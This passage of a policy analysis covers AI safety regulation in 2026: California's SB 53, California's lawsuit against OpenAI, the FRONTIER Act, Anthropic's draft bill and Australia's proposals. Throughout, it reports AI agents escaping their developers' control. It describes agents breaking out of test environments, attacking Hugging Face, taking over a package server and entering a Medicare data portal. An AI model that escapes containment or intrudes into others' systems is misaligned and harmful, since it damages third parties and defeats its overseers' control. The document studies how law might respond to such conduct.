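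$$\frac{20}{1{,}200} \approx 1.7\%.$$

Regulators seldom impose the maximum, though. At a tenth of the ceiling, the chance would have to be about 17%.

The fine alone is far too small to change a decision about an important release, although California could count several violations in one episode, and the first company to lose a case under the law would be embarrassed. The fine probably works better for duties that are easy to meet, such as publishing a document on time, where a company gains little by breaking the rule. A $1 million fine might well have led xAI to publish its late framework sooner in 2025.

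### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls it the first lawsuit by a state over these cyberattacks. Pennsylvania's attorney general had earlier joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from the company, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

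IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes Bonta's two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests its models, and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that this testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a considerable number of people and the harm outweighs its social value.

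The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites these two older laws on its title page, not SB 53. The state could still raise a breach of SB 53 under the first claim, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets it rely on violations of other laws. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles what SB 53 punishes. But neither claim, as IBTimes UK describes them, depends on SB 53.

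Bonta had practical reasons to prefer the older laws to SB 53. SB 53 provides for fines, whereas he wants a court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also requests $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the complaint, the penalties would total only $400,000. If a court instead counted each misled customer as a violation, a million misled customers would mean a penalty of $2.5 billion for each entity.

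The number 80 comes from OpenAI, which, according to the complaint, told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Bonta spoke of "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that these aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, and a rate can't be calculated without the number of test runs.

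OpenAI told NPR that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed intrusions by their own systems, so it is fair to ask why California sued only OpenAI. But other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI took adequate care. OpenAI also said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

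The two sides disagree about that cooperation. Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, the state got little detail about most of the 80 cases, even after a formal demand.

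The EU has a stronger tool for this. On 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can first request information, then evaluate a model itself, and finally order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. A company that ignores a formal request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to 3% of turnover, the same maximum as for breaching the safety duties.

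### The incentive to write a vague framework

SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep their safety frameworks vague, because they can be fined for violating them. If a company commits to testing its models every three months and then goes five months without a test, it has violated its framework and could owe $1 million. A company that committed to testing "regularly" would probably have done nothing wrong after the same gap.

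SB 53 limits this somewhat by listing the subjects a framework has to cover, but the company still chooses how precisely to cover them. It can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This improves on the unannounced revisions that Zhu found, although the law doesn't require the justification to be a good one.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have separate compliance frameworks, so companies may already be keeping their legal commitments apart from their voluntary ones. If only the compliance document is legally binding, a company can put its more ambitious promises in its voluntary framework. Companies may also separate the two because a regulator can more easily check a document that answers a statute point by point. Comparing the two documents clause by clause would help to tell which explanation is right. If the legal version is consistently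 vaguer on the same subject, the law is probably discouraging precision.

A vague framework doesn't fully protect a company. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Bonta's lawsuit goes further by using statements that OpenAI made outside any framework. If he wins, companies that write cautiously worded frameworks but boast about their safety elsewhere will be taking a legal risk. They could most easily avoid it by saying less in public, but outsiders would then have less to check.

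### Whether disclosure produces useful evidence

Supporters of these laws answer that the frameworks' exact wording matters less than the information the laws bring out. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the idea as building the information infrastructure that later AI policy will need. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

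*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the law as a critical first step and a way to ease the evidence dilemma that governments face. But it argues that California still needs better ways to evaluate companies' claims, more information on serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research. The report is well informed but not entirely detached. One contributor had co-written the California report behind the law and has since joined Anthropic. Others have moved to OpenAI and to the state office that receives the incident reports.

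*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year mostly supports this. Public information about the July attack came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary reports and outside investigators, and the figure of 80 became public through the attorney general's lawsuit.

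SB 53 may have produced more reports than outsiders can see. According to CalMatters' summary of the bill, incident reports and assessments of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. Confidentiality may make companies more candid with the state, as it probably did with the nuclear industry's inspectors. But it also means that if any of the 80 cases met the definition, the public can't check how many OpenAI reported.

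The state's summaries will be anonymised and aggregated, so they may not reveal which company has a problem. They will also include only what companies had to report. If most of the 80 cases fall outside the definition, the official record could show almost no incidents in a year when dozens of agents escaped, and a legislator relying on it might conclude that stricter rules were unnecessary.

Bonta's lawsuit makes this gap more important. It draws partly on incidents that OpenAI chose to disclose, so other companies may now hesitate to volunteer theirs. A reporting duty solves that problem for the incidents it covers, because companies can then be penalized for staying silent too. But the lawsuit gives them more reason to keep quiet about all other incidents.

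California can still widen the definition. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether the legislature should update the law's definitions. The 80 cases would be a good test of the current wording. The department could count how many of them a company would have had to report, and how many of the rest the department would have wanted to know about.

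## Proposals for mandatory evaluation and power to block a model

California would learn about more incidents under a wider reporting duty, but it would still have no power to stop a dangerous model. Several proposals would give a government that power, force companies to accept outside testing, or both.

### Five choices in a testing law

Anyone drafting such a law has to decide who tests the models, at what stage and with what access, who can block a model, and who bears the burden of proof. The burden of proof matters most when a test is inconclusive. An inconclusive result keeps the model off the market if the company has to show that it is safe, but allows the company to release it if the government has to show that it is dangerous.

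| Proposal | Who tests | Stage | Access | Who can stop a model | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | The company, and registered evaluators it may pay | Periodic reviews | The best models and unredacted reports, under Anthropic's published framework | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Government |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers, for the largest companies | Continuous, including internal use | Unredacted records at any time | The Secretary of Commerce | Government |
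| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | Before release | Code, training data and weights on request | The law itself, if a company doesn't take part | The company must comply, but need not prove safety |
| California's recommendations | Licensed verifiers, whom the state might assign | Training, development and release | Enough to carry out the tests | State officials, with court review afterwards | State |
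| Australia's planned law | The country's AI Safety Institute | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

### The bills in Congress

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft federal bill. Under the bill, an evaluator who found an "imminent" risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's control, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

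No other federal agency would be able to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. This restriction might prevent a repeat of the export controls that took Fable 5 offline in June.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that the draft's harm levels are high and that Anthropic, which wrote it, is a company it would regulate. The draft would also override some state laws. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, Democrats have largely resisted overriding state laws, while technology groups complain about the cost of following different rules in each state.

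The draft omits some of the tougher options that Anthropic (2026) listed in its June *Advanced AI Framework*, including letting an agency block a company's further releases until it corrects a violation, and assigning evaluators to companies at random. The framework also opposed overriding state law unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wrote on X that Anthropic's draft was "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use without going to court first. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a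 final one 90. Renewal would require a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, about 9% of daily revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year.

Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. That standard may allow more risk than it seems to. A model worth $200 billion to society would pass with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is $100 billion.

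Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act on gaps in a company's protections before a catastrophe is imminent. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI risk, called the bill a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

The bill came from a broader draft that had critics on several sides. A safety group said the draft did too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A House Democratic commission also found it inadequate, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding state laws a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Obernolte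 hoped for a hearing on FRONTIER in November and a possible floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department test every model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations before its release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A company would have to take part in order to release a model, but it could apparently still release one that got a worrying result. An author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, praised the bill in the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) as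 a foundation for stronger governance. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists fines of at least $1 million a day and shows no progress since the Senate sent the bill to committee in September 2025.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes narrower or more drastic plans from other members of Congress. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a working way to shut their systems down. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the federal standards institute develop ways to track and control AI agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently.

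### California and Australia

In September, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped, Governor Newsom asked for recommendations on outside checks and a shutdown mechanism. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that both had been in SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024.

He presented the results on 18 November. The state would set baseline standards, and independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that companies would have 48 hours to report critical incidents, instead of 15 days.

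Under California's proposal, state officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect at once, though the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger.

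The recommendations need legislation. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration has drafted it and that he wants it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature on it. The plan could still fail at the state or federal level, because the largest developers strongly opposed the 2024 bill and FRONTIER would stop California from adding such requirements.

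The Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* announced national standards for AI in July. A later consultation proposed safety duties for companies that train large models in the country, according to International Business Times Australia's *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards*. The government went further on 10 November, after learning that an OpenAI agent had entered a Medicare data portal in June. In a joint statement quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, ministers said "strong mandatory safety and security protections" would apply to every frontier company that wishes to operate in Australia.

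Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists duties to maintain security controls at every stage of development, accept independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would impose penalties. The government hasn't yet defined which companies the duties would cover, and a bill is not expected until early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*.

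Assistant minister Andrew Charlton explained the approach in an October speech, which *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026) summarises. He argued that voluntary codes are often too weak under competitive pressure, while detailed rules go out of date with each new generation of models. Companies would therefore be judged on their process for finding and managing risks, much as they are under workplace safety law. This could work for frontier AI, but the regulator would need to know what a good process looks like.

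### Licensing, liability and an agreed pace

Licensing would reverse the burden of proof. In the US, a company can't sell a new medicine until it has convinced the Food and Drug Administration that the product is safe and effective. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei prefers a comparison with aviation and thinks models, like aircraft, should pass technical inspections before release. Anthropic's draft is much weaker than aircraft certification, because a company could release a model unless a judge stopped it, whereas an airline can't fly a new type of aircraft until the regulator certifies it.

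In medicine, a US company must also send its plans to the regulator before it first tests an experimental drug on people, and the regulator has 30 days to object. A similar rule for AI would require a company to get permission before running its most dangerous tests, as well as before selling the model.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company but makes it pay for the harm. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute by Ball (2025), combines transparency with ordinary liability law and a three-year break from what it calls precautionary state regulation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Australia is considering a criminal version, a "failure to prevent" offence for developers who don't take reasonable steps to stop a model's harmful conduct.

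Liability is a weak deterrent to the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it owns. A company worth $200 billion that caused a $1 trillion disaster would bear at most a fifth of the loss, so it has too little reason to prevent one. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer could insist on precautions. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes to base them on. A shared pool like the nuclear industry's would at least give each developer a financial reason to watch the others.

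An agreed pace of development would address the competition between companies directly. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, while President Trump dismissed the idea. If an agreement stretched the doubling time of AI ability from four months to eight, ability would grow 2.8-fold in a year instead of eightfold.

Pacing AI development would require something companies and governments could measure and verify, such as the computing power used in a training run. The closest legal proposal is in California's report, which would require companies to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research and let the state cap that use. A cap in one state would do little if the same work could continue elsewhere, so pacing depends on international agreement more than any other proposal does.

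### Which proposals would have applied in July

A law that requires tests only before a model is released would not have covered the unreleased prototype responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face, however demanding the tests were.

| Design | Would it have covered the July test? | Could it have prevented the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Perhaps, through periodic reviews | Very unlikely, because of the high harm levels |
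| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Probably not by order, but an early report might have helped |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Probably not | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Perhaps | No, since OpenAI could already stop the run |
| California's recommendations | Yes | Possibly |
| Australia's planned law | Unclear | Possibly, if it enforced security controls at foreign developers |
| Licence to release a model | No | No |
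| Licence to run dangerous tests | Yes | Possibly |
| Liability and insurance | Yes, for the damage | Only if the company or its insurer had insisted on better isolation |
| Agreed pace | Only if it covered training and testing | Not by itself |

The FRONTIER bill would probably have made OpenAI report the takeover of its package server, which its staff knew about on 27 June. The bill requires developers to report when a model evades their control, even if nobody is hurt, and *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that breaking out of a test environment counts. An early report could have reached the government before OpenAI restarted the evaluation on 7 July.

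The government could then have done little. An emergency order requires an imminent catastrophic risk, and stolen code and credentials fall far short of $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has reached the harm levels in Anthropic's draft either. Under both bills, an order depends on the risk rather than the resulting damage, so a near miss could qualify. But in June, someone would have had to show that a disaster was close.

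The 72-hour limit for evaluators' reports is also long for an attack by agents. In July, the agents reached the internet about 76 hours before they first extracted credentials from Hugging Face's servers. An evaluator who recognised the danger immediately but took the full 72 hours to report it would have left the government about four hours to act.

California's 48-hour deadline would have expired on 29 June, eight days before the restart. The state's second ground for a shutdown, a serious risk of losing control, also fits what OpenAI's staff had seen. But the state would step in only if the developer couldn't or wouldn't contain the problem, and officials might well have accepted the repairs OpenAI made before the restart.

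The recommendation on containment might have helped more. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that under it, independent specialists would regularly test companies' procedures for halting training, disabling agents and cutting off access. Those tests could have exposed the shared package server as a weak point without anyone proving that a catastrophe was near.

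### What a 90-day review costs and buys

Suppose a law requires a 90-day review of every finished model before release, and ability doubles every four months. During the review, the best models improve by a factor of

$$2^{3/4} \approx 1.7.$$

Customers therefore get a model about three months behind the developer's best work. If every model waits 90 days, the gap stays the same and the models customers receive still improve at the same rate. The drug regulator aims to decide on a standard application in about ten months, and a review that long would put customers behind by a factor of 5.7.

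The delay would cost a company about $1 billion in sales if it has $40 billion in annual revenue and its new model would add 10%. Society loses less than that if customers buy a similar product elsewhere, and more if the model would have sped up medical research. The best open-weight models are about four months behind in general ability, so a review that covered only American companies would also use up most of those companies' lead.

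In return, testers get about 64 working days, roughly three times what outside testers have had in the better cases. An eight-week laboratory trial like the one in biology would fit, but only if a team and participants were ready to start. Software companies with access to the model could use the time to fix flaws it finds.

The review does little to prevent accidents before release. Unless the law also covers internal use, the developer can keep using the model while training the next one. Requiring approval for release might increase the risk of such accidents by keeping more capable models inside the company for longer.

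A review that costs $1 billion is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a $100 billion disaster by at least one percentage point. It would hardly ever be worthwhile to prevent a $1 billion accident, the threshold in FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft. The case for a long review therefore depends on preventing much larger disasters, and it is stronger for a model with new capabilities than for a small update.

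The same figures show why the burden of proof matters. Let $p$ be the chance that a model will cause the disaster, $H$ the cost if it does, and $C$ the cost of blocking a harmless model. Blocking is better when $pH > (1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H} = \frac{1}{101} \approx 1\%.$$

If the government had to prove that a disaster was more likely than not, it would need a $p$ above 50%. A judge could in principle find a 1% risk serious enough, but the word "imminent" in both bills suggests a much higher threshold.

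A review would cost less if it started during training. If testers did 60 of the 90 days' work on checkpoints, the release would slip by only 30 days, at about a third of the cost. They would then have to confirm that the final model hadn't changed in ways that mattered. They would also see some of what happens before release.

### Objections to mandatory testing

Tests may be too unreliable to be a legal condition for releasing a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the main requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, such as severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet. Suppose a regulator tests ten models a year, 2% of models are dangerous, and the test catches 80% of the dangerous models but also fails 10% of the safe ones. The regulator would block about one safe model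 a year and one dangerous model every six years.

That might still be worthwhile if a dangerous model could cause a $100 billion disaster and blocking a safe one costs $1 billion. But few companies would accept it without resisting, and the real error rates are unknown. Weak tests are a better argument against a pass mark than against all mandatory evaluation, because inspectors can check whether a company has isolated its test computers, or whether staff respond to alerts, without measuring exactly how dangerous a model is.

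Those inspectors would be hard to find. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, responded to its government's plan by asking, "Where are those people in the plan?" *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a similar complaint about the American bill, which gives a new official 180 days to write three sets of rules. If capabilities doubled every four months, models would become 2.8 times as capable in that period. The official could raise but not lower the computing threshold above which the law covers a model, so dangerous models trained with less computing power could escape the rules.

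Licensed private verifiers would ease the government's shortage of experts, but they would hire from the same small group. Anthropic's framework recommends building a government team that could eventually replace outside evaluators, and the government could require companies to fund it. Building that team takes years, which is a reason to begin mandatory evaluation with the few largest developers.

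Large companies may also capture the system. Technology companies spent millions on lobbying in California in 2025 and threatened to leave the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws* (2025), and activists said politicians weakened several bills as a result. The current proposals place their heaviest duties on the largest developers, so they mostly avoid the common worry that big companies welcome regulation because it burdens small rivals.

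Companies' influence over their evaluators is harder to prevent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. California's report suggests having officials assign the auditors. FRONTIER would let companies choose their own verifiers, but the government could revoke a verifier's licence, and Congress's auditor would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent.

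Companies also worry about their secrets being stolen, particularly under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would let the Energy Department demand a model's weights. Every additional copy gives thieves another target. If the developer and the government each had a 5% annual chance of having the weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be nearly 10% a year. Testers can avoid most of this risk by working on the developer's computers. Anthropic's framework would also forbid evaluators from keeping confidential material, but leave them largely free to publish their concerns.

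Finally, developers could move abroad. Moving is much less useful if a rule applies to anyone who sells in a large market, which is why Australia's shift from companies that train there to companies that operate there is important. Open weights are a harder problem. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable. Under FRONTIER, publishing a model's weights can count as a substantial change that requires a new public report, but published weights can't be recalled. A foreign developer with no business in the US could also ignore the law. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind on hacking, so blocking an American model would delay the spread of its abilities by a few months, unless foreign developers' countries adopt similar rules.
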